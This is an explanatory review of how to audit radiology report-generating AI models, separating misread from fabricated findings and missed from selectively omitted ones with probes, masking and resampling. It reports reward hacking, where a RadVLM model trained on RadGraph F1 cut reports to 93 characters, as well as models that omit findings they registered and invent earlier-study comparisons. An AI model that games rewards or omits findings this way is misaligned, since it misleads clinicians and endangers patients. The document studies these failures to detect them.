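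The study also shows why testing with a blank image can be misleading. When Patel and Liu replaced the visual tokens with zeros, the score fell to 0.3217, so the scans appear to contribute 0.0620, or 16% of the total. But the model was never trained on zeroed tokens, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Scans from another patient are at least the kind of input the model was trained on.

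Patel and Liu then tried to make the model rely more on the images. They withheld the earlier report in 30% of training steps and penalised the model if swapping the earlier scans made too little difference to its predictions. The contribution of the scans rose from 0.0263 to 0.0387, while the overall score fell slightly, from 0.3896 to 0.3837. A hospital choosing between the two versions by score alone would have picked the one that relied less on the images.

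### Generating the report again

For the next test, the auditor keeps the image and instructions the same and generates perhaps ten more drafts. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable words, and raising it makes the drafts vary more. If a statement appears in only a few drafts, the model gave it a low probability.

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) automated this check. It generates one draft at a low temperature and ten at a higher one, and GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the first. For a report generator called MedVersa, RadFlag flagged sentences that fewer than six drafts supported. Of the 201 sentences it flagged, 147 (73%) disagreed with the radiologist's report. But six or more drafts supported another 375 sentences that also disagreed with the report, so RadFlag caught only 28% of all the sentences that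 disagreed. Results also varied by subject. Of the flagged sentences, 54 of 63 about devices disagreed with the report, compared with 9 of 16 about the pleura.

RadFlag assumes that a model is less confident when it is wrong, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for every model. Even where it holds, a statement's instability across repeated reports suggests that it is false but doesn't show why. The model could be occasionally misreading a faint shadow or occasionally fabricating a finding out of weak habit. An opacity that appears in every report is just as ambiguous, since the model can misread the same effusion edge ten times in a row or repeat a phrase that often out of strong habit.

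Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, give an extreme example of a model that answers consistently while making little use of the image. They reworded questions about chest X-rays and also asked them without the image. On 732 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection, the LLaVA-Rad model changed its answer under at least one rewording for only 1.5% of questions. For the other 98.5%, its answer stayed the same when the image was removed. The model was still right 82.6% of the time, because the correct answer to most of the questions was "yes".

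Training a model to be consistent can make its answers depend less on the image. After Sadanandan and Behzadan trained all the layers of MedGemma to answer reworded questions alike, the share of questions on which its answers varied fell from 42.9% to 4.1%. But the number of answers that changed when they removed the image also fell, from 44 of 98 to 19 of 98. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only for consistency learned to give every question the same answer.

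An unchanged answer still doesn't prove that the image had no effect on the model. Removing the image shifted LLaVA-Rad's probabilities for "yes" and "no" in nearly every case, though not enough to change the answer. The image may have raised or lowered the model's confidence in an answer it would have given anyway.

### Asking for the location

Some models can draw a box around a finding. If the box for the opacity covers the upper edge of the effusion, a radiologist can see what the model might have mistaken for diseased lung. If it covers clear lung or lies outside the chest, fabrication is more likely. But the model can place a box using the words alone, because "right lower lobe" roughly indicates where to draw it. The box therefore only suggests where to look, and the auditor still has to test whether the statement depends on that part of the image.

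One way to test whether a model misread or fabricated a finding is to hide the relevant area of the image and run the model again. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 452 true findings that radiologists had marked. Blacking out the marked area changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image, compared with 9.6% to 15.3% for blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest.

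A statement that stays the same when one marked area is masked may still depend on the image. RAD-DINO receives no text, so language habit cannot explain its answers, yet it changed only 6.3% of them when the marked area was masked. It must have been using other parts of the image. In some cases, this was because the finding had a second marked area that remained visible.

### Checking for an earlier study

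Comparisons with earlier studies are easier to test, because the auditor can check the patient's record and the model's input. A comparison has no basis if no earlier study exists or the model didn't receive it, even if "unchanged" happens to be true. The record may omit scans done at another hospital. The auditor can check a claim about a telephone call in the same way, since the model could only have information about the call if the hospital's software supplied it.

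If the model received an earlier study, the comparison could be a misreading, and the auditor can test this by swapping the order of the two studies. A model that compares the images should then report "better" where it had reported "worse". When Patel and Liu tried this, the direction of change in BrainDiff's reports flipped only 27.3% of the time.

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* measured how often a model invents comparisons with earlier studies and whether training with clinical context makes it do so less. The researchers trained one version of MedGemma on single images and another with additional views, the reason for the scan, the imaging technique and any earlier studies. They gave both versions only the current image and counted the reports that contained any of 33 expressions, such as "unchanged", "new" and "improved".

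| Section of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) |
| Impression | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) |

The second version had presumably learned to make comparisons mainly when it had something to compare. Its clinical accuracy on this test was similar or slightly better in most groups of reports. Deleting comparisons from the training reports, as *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* did, removed a larger share of the invented ones, but a model trained that way has no examples of real comparisons to learn from. The second version's improvement can't be attributed to earlier studies alone, because the other context changed at the same time.

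The percentages are also approximate, because some words on the list, such as "increased" and "developing", can describe a single image. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) compared a similar automatic count with radiologists' judgments. The two agreed on more than 80% of reports, and when they differed, the automatic count was usually too high. Rates from different papers aren't directly comparable because word lists also vary. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), for example, uses 43 expressions instead of 33.

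Removing invented comparisons doesn't necessarily make the rest of a report more accurate. The 2024 preference study trained a model to favour text without references to earlier scans, and experts reviewed its reports on 33 imaging studies. In one version, the share of reports with such references fell from 33% to 18%, but the share with a clinically significant error rose from 64% to 85%. Another version also reached 18%, with significant errors in 70% of reports. With only 33 imaging studies, these differences are uncertain.

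### Putting the results together

Because each test can mislead, an auditor needs several that agree. Suppose the tests on the invented draft's opacity give these results, which are also invented:

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more drafts from the same image | Opacity in 9 | The error is systematic; either cause is possible |
| Drafts for 20 other patients with an effusion and no opacity | Opacity in 2 | Something about this image matters |
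| Normal image with the same preceding words | Opacity much less probable | The words alone are not enough |
| Requested location | Upper edge of the effusion | There is something the model could have misread |
| Ten drafts with that edge blurred | Opacity in 1 | The statement depends on that area |
| Ten drafts with a similar area blurred elsewhere | Opacity in 9 | Blurring alone does not remove it |

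These results support calling the opacity misread. If it had appeared in 17 of the 20 other patients' drafts, remained probable with a normal image and still appeared after the blurring, fabrication would be the better explanation. If the results conflict, the auditor should keep the label "false finding, cause unknown".

### Detecting unsupported phrases automatically

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, combine several of these ideas in a detector called CLEAR. They define a visually irrelevant hallucination as a statement that the image doesn't adequately support or that contradicts it. This covers both fabricated and misread findings, as well as false denials. CLEAR works in four steps:

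1. It splits the draft into short clinical phrases.
2. For each phrase, another model, MAIRA-2, proposes the relevant area of the image. If it finds none, CLEAR uses the whole image.
3. CLEAR blurs that area, and the original model writes a new draft.
4. A small trained model estimates the risk that the phrase is unsupported. It considers whether the phrase survived, how its wording changed, and how well the phrase matched the image before and after blurring.

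For MedGemma's drafts on MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR reached an AUROC of 79.75%, compared with 76.60% for the best competing method. On AUPRC, a related measure based on precision and recall, it scored 90.23% against 85.10%. Random guessing would score an AUPRC equal to the share of phrases that were unsupported, so the higher AUPRC figures don't mean the detector is nearly perfect. For Lingshu's drafts, CLEAR's AUROC was almost 10 points better than the next method's, but two competitors had slightly higher AUPRCs.

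Two language models labeled each draft by comparing it with the reference report, so a real finding that the radiologist didn't mention could count as a hallucination. Zou and colleagues kept only the labels on which both models agreed. To check CLEAR another way, they took 100 supported phrases and made a small edit to each, such as changing the side or reversing a denial, and clinicians reviewed all 200 original and edited phrases. On the report phrases in this set, CLEAR's AUROC was 80.10%, compared with 76.69% for RadFlag. None of these labels records why a statement was wrong, so an auditor can't tell from a high risk score whether the model fabricated or misread the finding.

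CLEAR also can't find a healed rib fracture that the draft never mentions, because it has no phrase about the fracture to test, no area to blur and no wording to compare. RadFlag has the same limitation because it scores only the sentences in the first draft. Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude omitted findings from their definition of hallucination, whereas the review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) includes them. A hospital that buys a "hallucination detector" should check which definition it uses, since a draft with no flagged phrases may still leave out an urgent finding.

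A false denial leaves a phrase to test, so CLEAR could flag "No pneumothorax" in the invented draft. But CLEAR has the most difficulty with denials and normal statements. They appeared in 87.4% of the cases where it failed to flag an unsupported phrase and in 79.6% of its false alarms. A correct denial has no abnormality to blur, so the phrase may survive the test whether or not the model examined the image. To find a silent omission, an auditor has to start from the image or a reference standard instead of the draft.

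## Testing whether an unreported finding was missed or left out

When a reference standard shows that a draft doesn't mention a finding, an auditor can test whether the model had detected it. The auditor can ask the model about the finding directly or train a probe to read it from the model's internal activations. Either way, the auditor has to run the same test on similar images that don't show the finding. If the results are the same with and without the finding, the test gives no evidence that the model detected it.

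### Asking about the finding

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the first test on five models in *Decompose and Describe*. They used CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with radiologists' reports and labels for 18 abnormalities. For each scan, a model answered a yes-or-no question about each abnormality and separately wrote a full report. A program called RadBERT then extracted the abnormalities from the report, so the researchers could score both the answers and the report against the same labels. The percentages below are averages over the 18 abnormalities.

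| Model | F1, asked | F1, reporting | Recall, asked | Recall, reporting | Precision, asked | Precision, reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 31.4 | 17.8 | 85.0 | 18.1 | 22.7 | 37.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 20.6 | 13.7 | 27.9 | 12.4 | 33.7 | 39.4 |
| Lingshu | 24.6 | 7.1 | 59.3 | 5.4 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| HuluMed | 46.3 | 21.3 | 87.2 | 15.4 | 33.4 | 52.5 |
| RadSight | 49.7 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 30.9 | 45.1 | 43.9 |

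Every model's F1 was 6.9 to 25.0 points higher when it was asked about findings than when it wrote a report. Wang and colleagues call this the diagnosis-to-report gap. It was largest for HuluMed, which stated only 15.4% of the abnormalities in its reports but answered "yes" to 87.2% of the questions about them. On a collection of abdominal scans, HuluMed's recall was 78.1% when asked and 4.0% when reporting.

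HuluMed answered "yes" when asked about most of the findings its reports left out, but this may not show that it had detected them. Its precision when asked was only 33.4%, so about two in three of its "yes" answers were wrong. A model that answered "yes" to every question would have perfect recall without using the scan.

### Correcting for models that answer "yes" too readily

To check for this, Wang and colleagues repeated the questions with another patient's scan. CT-CHAT still answered "yes" to 80.0% of the questions about abnormalities the original patient had, compared with 85.0% when it was given the right scan. HuluMed's rate fell from 87.2% to 52.5%. The researchers also calculated that answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 31.0%, which is almost the same as CT-CHAT's score and higher than MedGemma's or Lingshu's, but well below HuluMed's and RadSight's.

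An auditor can allow for this tendency by asking the same question about scans that don't show the finding. Suppose a model answers "yes" for a share *y*<sub>1</sub> of scans with the finding and a share *y*<sub>0</sub> of comparable scans without it. The standard correction for guessing then estimates the share of findings that the model detected:

$$k = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{1 - y_0}$$

The formula assumes that the model always answers "yes" when it detects the finding, and otherwise answers "yes" as often as it does for scans without the finding.

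The published results are enough for a rough estimate of *k*. About 19% of the abnormalities on the list are present in an average CT-RATE scan (3.43 of 18, by the count of Liang and colleagues). Of 1,000 questions, about 190 would therefore concern an abnormality that is present. Over all questions together, HuluMed's recall was 88.6% and its precision 32.5%, so it would answer "yes" to about 168 of the 190 and to about 350 of the other 810. Its *y*<sub>0</sub> is therefore about 43%, and *k* is about 80%. The same calculation for all five models gives:

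| Model | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Detected, after correction | Stated in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 82% | 78% | 18% | 25% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 30% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| Lingshu | 55% | 49% | 10% | 7% |
| HuluMed | 89% | 43% | 80% | 18% |
| RadSight | 63% | 19% | 54% | 36% |

The gap remains after the correction for HuluMed and, to a lesser extent, RadSight. It disappears for CT-CHAT because its reports already state more abnormalities than its answers show it can detect. The small differences for MedGemma and Lingshu are within the error of this rough estimate.

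The correction may also be too strict. RadBERT, which reads only text, reproduces the CT-RATE labels from the radiologists' reports with an F1 of 98%, so the labels mostly record what the radiologists wrote. Some of the "wrong" answers may be real findings that the radiologists didn't mention.

For a single unreported finding, the comparison scans should resemble the audited one in everything except the finding. To test the pneumothorax in the invented case, an auditor would choose scans from patients who also have a right effusion and an enlarged heart. The auditor should ask the questions in a new conversation, because a model that can see its own draft may repeat it. The auditor can also ask the opposite question, as RadRef does, and disregard the answers if the model says "yes" to both.

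### Using the probability of "yes"

A model's output probabilities can contain information that is missing from its answer. Wang and colleagues ranked the scans by the probability each model gave to "yes". CT-CHAT answered "yes" to most questions whether or not the abnormality was present, but its ranking had an AUROC of 0.70. The AUROC fell to 0.51 when the model was given another patient's scan, so the ranking depended on the image.

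Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case of the same problem in a small text-only language model. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, and a probe of its internal activations reached 0.96. The model's preference for "yes" was too strong for any conclusion to reverse. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

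An auditor who can see these probabilities should therefore compare the audited scan's probability with those of the comparison scans. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 for the patient with the pneumothorax and less than 0.10 for 39 of 40 patients without one, it has responded to something in the image even though its answer is "no".

### Whether the question makes the model look again

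Even a reliable "yes" shows only that the model can detect the finding when asked. The model might still have missed the finding while writing the report, just as a radiologist might notice a fracture only after a colleague asks about the ribs.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that naming possible diseases may change how much a model uses the scan. They built another model and trained one version to write reports directly and a second to list the abnormalities first. While listing abnormalities, the second version directed 14.4% of its attention to the scan, compared with 5.0% for the first version while writing its report. The second version's lists contained 48.1% of the abnormalities and its reports 47.3%, compared with 22.2% for the first version's reports. However, attention is only indirect evidence that a model is using the scan.

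The researchers also included the list of 18 diseases in the report-writing instructions for the original five models, without further training. HuluMed's recall rose from 15.4% to 59.5%, but its precision fell from 52.5% to 31.0%, close to its precision when answering questions. F1 rose for all five models. With a checklist, a report can therefore include many of the findings that a model confirms when asked, but also many of its false "yes" answers.

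Training the models on pairs of scans and reports improved most of them, but they still reported less accurately than they answered when asked about findings directly. HuluMed's reporting F1 rose to 37.7%, still 8.6 points below its score when asked, and CT-CHAT's stayed at about 18%. Training the models to list the abnormalities before writing the report added another 5.0 to 13.0 points. HuluMed reached 45.0%, with a recall of 42.9% and a precision of 57.4%. When the models also handled each region of the chest separately, HuluMed reached 51.4%, above its original score when asked.

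The lists used in training gave the models more training in recognising diseases, so the models may have become better at detecting abnormalities as well as at reporting them. These gains therefore don't show that the models had already detected the extra findings. The gains from the checklist are easier to interpret because the models stayed the same.

### Reading the model's internal activations

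A probe avoids the problem of a leading question because researchers can apply it to the model's activations before the model writes anything. To train one, they record the report generator's activations for many labelled scans, fit the probe to predict the labels without changing the generator, and test it on scans that weren't used for training.

Liang and colleagues, whose probes detected abnormalities better than the written reports did, also traced where the information was lost, using the same 18 CT-RATE abnormalities. The probes' average AUROC was 0.848 on the visual tokens from the image encoder and stayed between 0.839 and 0.848 at every tested layer of the language model. The reports averaged 0.739, so the drop of 0.109 occurred when the model turned its activations into words. The drop was 0.100 with a different image encoder and 0.112 with a different language model, MedGemma-27B.

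A fall in AUROC could mean that the generator registers many abnormalities and then leaves them out, but AUROC can also fall when a graded score becomes a plain statement, even if nothing else is lost. In the earlier example of four patients, the scores (0.9 and 0.4 with a pneumothorax, 0.6 and 0.1 without) gave an AUROC of 0.75. If a report states a pneumothorax whenever the score exceeds 0.5, one patient with a pneumothorax and one without get a positive report, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The report matches the thresholded score for every patient, but it no longer ranks patients who fall on the same side of the threshold.

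The precision and recall figures in the appendix of the SelfCue paper allow a fairer comparison, because they turn the probe's scores into a yes-or-no list too:

| | Precision | Recall | Abnormalities named per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | 0.509 | 0.338 | 2.37 |
| Probe's list | 0.574 | 0.491 | 2.54 |

For yes-or-no statements, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A rough calculation from these figures gives about 0.71 for the probe's list and 0.63 for the report's plain statements. Turning the probe's scores into a list therefore lowers AUROC by about 0.14, which is more than the total drop that Liang and colleagues measured. But the list still has better precision and recall than the report, so the change of format can't be the full explanation.

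The report's published AUROC of 0.739 is higher than 0.63 because RadBERT gives each abnormality a probability instead of a yes or no. These probabilities evidently reflect information in the wording of reports that don't clearly state the abnormality.

*Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* shows a similar but smaller difference in another CT report generator. A probe of the visual tokens reached an F1 of 0.495, while the reports reached 0.429. Choosing the best cut-off for each abnormality raised the reports' score to 0.448, but the researchers chose those cut-offs on the test scans.

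### Putting the probe's list into the report

Liang and colleagues then tried to recover the lost findings with a method they call SelfCue. It works in four steps:

1. A probe reads the generator's activations and lists the abnormalities it considers likely.
2. Software turns the list into a sentence, such as "Findings to report: Atelectasis, Consolidation", and adds it to the instructions.
3. At each word, the generator calculates its scores for the next token twice, once with the sentence and once without it.
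4. The software combines the two sets of scores and picks the token with the highest result.

The combination is

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_{\text{cond}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{cond}} - \ell_{\text{plain}})$$

where *ℓ*<sub>cond</sub> is a token's score with the sentence, *ℓ*<sub>plain</sub> is its score without it, and *α* sets how strongly the sentence counts. Liang and colleagues used an *α* of 1. Suppose that "consolidation" scores 2.0 with the sentence and 1.0 without it, while "clear" scores 2.5 and 3.0. With the sentence alone, the generator would still write "clear". The formula gives "consolidation" 3.0 and "clear" 2.0, so the generator writes "consolidation". Something similar happened with one of the test scans. The ordinary report omitted a consolidation, adding the sentence to the instructions didn't help, and the full method included it. A hiatal hernia on the same scan was missing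 from the probe's list and stayed out of every report.

Across all scans, recall rose from 0.338 to 0.452 and precision from 0.509 to 0.577. The reports listed about as many abnormalities as before, 2.40 per scan, but more of them were correct.

Measured by F1<sub>max</sub>, the F1 score at the best cut-off for each abnormality, SelfCue closed 59% to 64% of the gap between the ordinary reports and the probe, depending on the encoder and language model. This is good evidence that the gap doesn't come mainly from putting scores into words, since SelfCue also produces written reports and RadBERT scored them in the same way.

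SelfCue is weaker evidence that the original generator had registered the findings, because it gives the generator a list of abnormalities to report. The generator mostly followed that list, including 90% of the listed abnormalities that were present and 86% of those that were absent. When the list was made from the correct labels, F1 reached 0.869.

The ordinary reports are more informative about omissions. They left out 49.5% of the abnormalities that the probe correctly listed and 85% of those it failed to list. Since the probe listed 49% of the abnormalities that were present, roughly 36% of all omissions were of abnormalities it had listed, and these are the candidates for selective omission. A lower cut-off for the probe's list would turn more omissions into candidates, but it would also add more abnormalities that aren't there.

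Liang and colleagues also trained a version of the generator on SelfCue's reports. This version receives only the scan and ordinary instructions, with no list. Its recall was 0.434 and its precision 0.580, close to SelfCue's own results. The image encoder hadn't changed, so it had already captured enough to support better reports. But the training changed the language model and the projector, which may have learned to interpret visual tokens that the original generator could not use.

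### Information that the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can retain information from earlier processing that no later step uses. In the SelfCue study, a probe of the encoder's visual tokens worked about as well as one inside the language model, and replacing one with the other changed the results by at most 0.008. The probe inside the language model may therefore be detecting information that passed through the model without affecting the report.

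Experiments on other models show that a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' tokens, but replacing those tokens with ones from another image had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens changed the answer, although a probe could recover little from them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found informative probes in two models that handle both images and text. Altering the activations that the probe identified had a clear, specific effect in Chameleon-7B but none in BAGEL.

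An auditor can test in the same way whether the model used the information. For the pneumothorax, the auditor could replace some of the activations with those from a similar patient without one, then check whether the model becomes more likely to write "no pneumothorax". If it does, the original activations were making that denial less likely, though not by enough to prevent it. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the information may also be present in activations the auditor didn't replace.

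The probe may also have learned to detect something that often accompanies the finding instead of the finding itself. Physicians treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a probe for pneumothorax could score well by detecting drains. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of reasoning errors in language models, reduces this kind of problem by testing pairs of texts that are identical except for one inserted error. The nearest equivalent in imaging is a pair of X-rays of one patient, one taken shortly before the lung collapsed and the other shortly after, before anyone inserted a drain. Such pairs are rare, so an auditor will usually have to match different patients.

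### Small findings and weak probes

A low probe score doesn't prove that the model missed the finding, particularly if the finding is small. Many probes, including the one Liang and colleagues used, average the activations over the whole image. If a healed rib fracture appears in two of MAIRA-2's 1,369 squares, those squares contribute about 0.15% of the average, and a clear local signal can disappear.

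In *EasyLens*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that medical models lose small lesions in this way. Their method picks out squares that resemble known lesions and strengthens the signal from them, without retraining the model. On CT images with subtle lesions, it raised MedGemma 1.5's score for counting regions with a lesion from 42.9 to 66.7. Some of the information was probably present in the individual squares, but the method also adds features from other patients' lesions, so the model didn't rely only on what it had originally encoded.

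An auditor should be careful with word probabilities, because a higher probability for "nodule" doesn't necessarily mean that the model has detected one. In the same study, Lin and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to words for the lesion in the first three tokens of its report. Their method raised this score from 3.9 to 32.4 for a model called LLaVA-Med, but the model became no better at counting or locating the affected regions.

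To test a small finding, an auditor should therefore first confirm that the probe works on other patients with the same finding, then probe the squares around the finding in this patient's image. If the probe can't detect healed rib fractures in general, its result can't show whether the model missed this one.

### What to conclude from the two tests

In the table below, "yes" means the model answers "yes" clearly more often than it does for similar patients without the finding. "High" means the probe's score is clearly above its scores for those patients.

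| Model's answer | Probe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Selectively omitted. Altering the activations can strengthen the case by showing that the model uses the information. |
| Yes | Low | The model can detect the finding when asked. The probe may be too weak, or the question may have made the model look again. Try a local probe, and record the cause as unknown if it is also low. |
| No | High | The information is present, but the model may not use it. Call the finding selectively omitted only if the probability of "yes" is also raised, or if altering the activations changes what the model writes. |
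| No | Low | Missed, provided that both tests detect the same kind of finding in other patients. Otherwise, cause unknown. |

Suppose the tests on the invented chest X-ray give these results, which are also invented:

| Test | Left pneumothorax | Healed rib fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Ten differently worded questions | "Yes" to 9 | "Yes" to 8 |
| The same questions for 40 similar patients without the finding | "Yes" to 6% | "Yes" to 74% |
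| Probe's score for this patient | Higher than for 39 of the 40 | Higher than for 22 of the 40 |
| Probe's AUROC for this finding in other patients | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Activations replaced with those of a patient without the finding | "No pneumothorax" becomes more probable | Not tested |

The model selectively omitted the pneumothorax. Its answers and activations both reflected the finding, but it wrote in the draft that there was none. A developer should therefore look for the fault in how the model writes reports.

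It is still unknown why the report doesn't mention the rib fracture. The model answered "yes" to most of the questions, but it did so almost as often for patients without a fracture. The low probe score doesn't settle the matter either, because this probe can barely detect healed fractures in any patient. The auditor could record the fracture as missed if a local probe that worked on other patients found nothing here and the probability of "yes" was no higher than for patients without a fracture.

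### Auditing without access to the model's internals

Hospitals often buy report-writing software that doesn't expose its activations. What an auditor can do then depends on what the software does allow.

An auditor without access to a model's internal activations may lose little if the model accepts questions and shows the probabilities of its answers. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe raised AUROC over the model's own yes-or-no scores by 0.076 for the smallest model, but by only 0.008 for one about 13 times as large. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding internal activations to information from the output improved error detection by between 0.002 and 0.060. Both studies used text-only models, so the difference could be larger for medical images.

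If the software answers questions but doesn't show their probabilities, the auditor can ask each question in several ways and compare the answers with those for similar patients. The auditor can also blur parts of the image, which helps to tell misread from fabricated findings too. If the answer changes to "no" only when the edge of the left lung is blurred, the original answer probably depended on the pneumothorax.

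If a product accepts only an image and returns a report, an auditor can generate the report ten or more times, provided the software allows its output to vary. If the pneumothorax appears in three of ten reports for this patient and in none of 400 reports for 40 similar patients without one, the model is responding to it, even though most of its reports leave it out. If it never appears, the auditor can compare how often the model denies a pneumothorax in patients with and without one. A model that writes "no pneumothorax" for 95% of patients without one but only 70% of patients with one is detecting some of them, and sometimes leaves out the denial without stating the finding. This comparison needs many patients, and it can't show which of the omitted pneumothoraces the model detected.

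An auditor who has only the finished drafts can't run any of these tests. Putting the same questions to another model, even one from the same developer, would show only what that model can detect. The auditor should record each omission as "unreported, cause unknown" and ask the vendor to run the tests, including the comparisons with patients who don't have the finding.

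## Why a system leaves out findings it has registered

A model can leave a finding out of its draft even when tests indicate that it registered the finding. Liang and colleagues traced the loss to the step where activations become words, which locates the fault but does not explain it. The model may have learned the habit from radiologists' reports, or it may tend to produce common sentences. A training reward may have favoured the omission, or the product's instructions and settings may exclude the finding. Most studies of these causes counted omissions without testing whether the model had registered the findings, so they give better evidence about what makes models report less than about why a particular finding is missing.

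### Habits copied from radiologists' reports

A model that learns to reproduce radiologists' reports also learns to leave out what radiologists leave out. In Kobayashi and colleagues' study, radiologists' reports omitted up to 43.8% of the enlarged hearts that the study's readers saw.

*Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) describes a model that writes reports from a single frontal X-ray. Its training reports could omit visible findings that radiologists judged irrelevant for the particular patient, which the researchers call an unavoidable ceiling on what the model can describe. They did not measure how many findings it lost this way. Because the model lacked the patient histories that the radiologists had, it could learn that radiologists often leave out an enlarged heart without learning when that is safe.

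If copied habits are the cause, the model's omissions should match the radiologists'. It might rarely mention the heart on intensive care X-rays taken to check a tube, yet answer questions about the heart as well on those images as on others. If the software accepts a reason for the scan, an auditor can take an image whose draft report left out an enlarged heart and change the reason from "check tube position" to "suspected heart failure". If the new draft mentions the enlarged heart, the model had probably registered it the first time. The auditor should make the same change for patients with normal hearts, because the new reason might prompt the model to report an enlarged heart in anyone.

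### Preference for common sentences

The way software picks words can suppress a finding even when the model gives it a probability above 50%. Suppose a model gives three sentences reporting a lung nodule a probability of 20% each, for a total of 60%, and gives "No lung nodules" 40%. If the four sentences begin with different words, software that always picks the most probable word will write "No lung nodules". Rare findings are at a greater disadvantage, since the model seldom gives them a high probability.

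Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) call the extreme form of this "template collapse" in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*. They tested four CT report generators on CT-RATE. One, CT-CHAT, produced a single normal template for 28.9% of the test cases, compared with 0.8% in the radiologists' reports. The four generators' recall ranged from 0% to 8.8% for the rarest quarter of the 18 abnormalities and from 18.7% to 30.0% for the most common quarter.

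Poor detection could also explain low recall, so the researchers tried three image encoders. For each, they measured the F1 of a classifier that used only the encoder's output, of an ordinary report generator, and of their own system, CLarGen:

| System | F1 with CT-CLIP | F1 with Curia | F1 with HLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| Ordinary generator | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
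| CLarGen | 0.342 | 0.431 | 0.486 |

The best encoder raised the classifier's F1 by a third but hardly changed the ordinary generator's reports, so something after the encoder was limiting those reports. This doesn't prove that the generator had registered the findings. The classifier learned from labels for the 18 abnormalities, but the generator's language model may never have learned to interpret the same features.

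CLarGen separates detection from writing. A classifier estimates which abnormalities are present, software retrieves five reports on other patients with similar findings, and a language model writes the draft from the classifier's labels and those reports. Recall for the rarest quarter of abnormalities rose to 62.8%, but precision was lower than CT-CHAT's (40.5% against 49.3%). Word overlap with the radiologists' reports was also lower, so a hospital choosing by that measure would have picked CT-CHAT, which repeats a template.

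Near-identical drafts for different patients are one sign that a system is leaving out findings it has registered, and an auditor can look for them without a reference standard. Other signs are much lower recall for rare findings than for common ones, and a finding that appears in some drafts when the auditor raises the sampling temperature.

### Rewards used in training

After training a model to imitate reports, developers may continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports on the same image, and a program gives each a score, called the reward. Training then makes the better-scoring reports more probable. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each report's reward *R<sub>i</sub>* counts relative to the others in its group:

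$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four reports score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their values of *A* are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The model becomes more likely to write reports like the fourth and less likely to write ones like the first. If the fourth scored higher because it left out a finding, training reinforces the omission.

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) compares four rewards for training one chest X-ray model, RadVLM. Two of them, BERTScore and GLEU, measure similarity of wording.

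| Reward | Average length, characters | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 207 | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0% | 25.8% |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5% | 23.9% |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0% | 25.3% |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1% | 20.1% |

With RadGraph F1 as the reward, the reports shrank to less than half their length, and RadGraph F1 was the only score that improved. Gundersen and colleagues see strong signs of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. They don't report precision and recall separately, so the fall in CheXbert F1 may not be entirely due to omissions. But the average report was only 93 characters long, shorter than the five short sentences of the invented draft, so it had little room for findings. The RadCliQ reward also shortened the reports but made them more accurate, so brevity alone wasn't the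 problem.

Rewards that compare a draft with a radiologist's report can also teach a model to copy the radiologist's omissions. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) rewards overlap with the radiologist's wording, measured by BLEU-4. If the radiologist didn't mention a healed rib fracture, a draft that correctly mentions it adds several words that don't match the radiologist's report.

### Better reports from the same image features

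Reinforcement learning could improve what a model detects or only what it writes. *Beyond Language Optimization* (Zuo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-VL on MIMIC-CXR, first by imitation and then with GRPO. GRPO made the reports more accurate. Swapping the image encoders of the models from before and after GRPO barely changed the accuracy of either. Keeping the encoder fixed during GRPO also made almost no difference.

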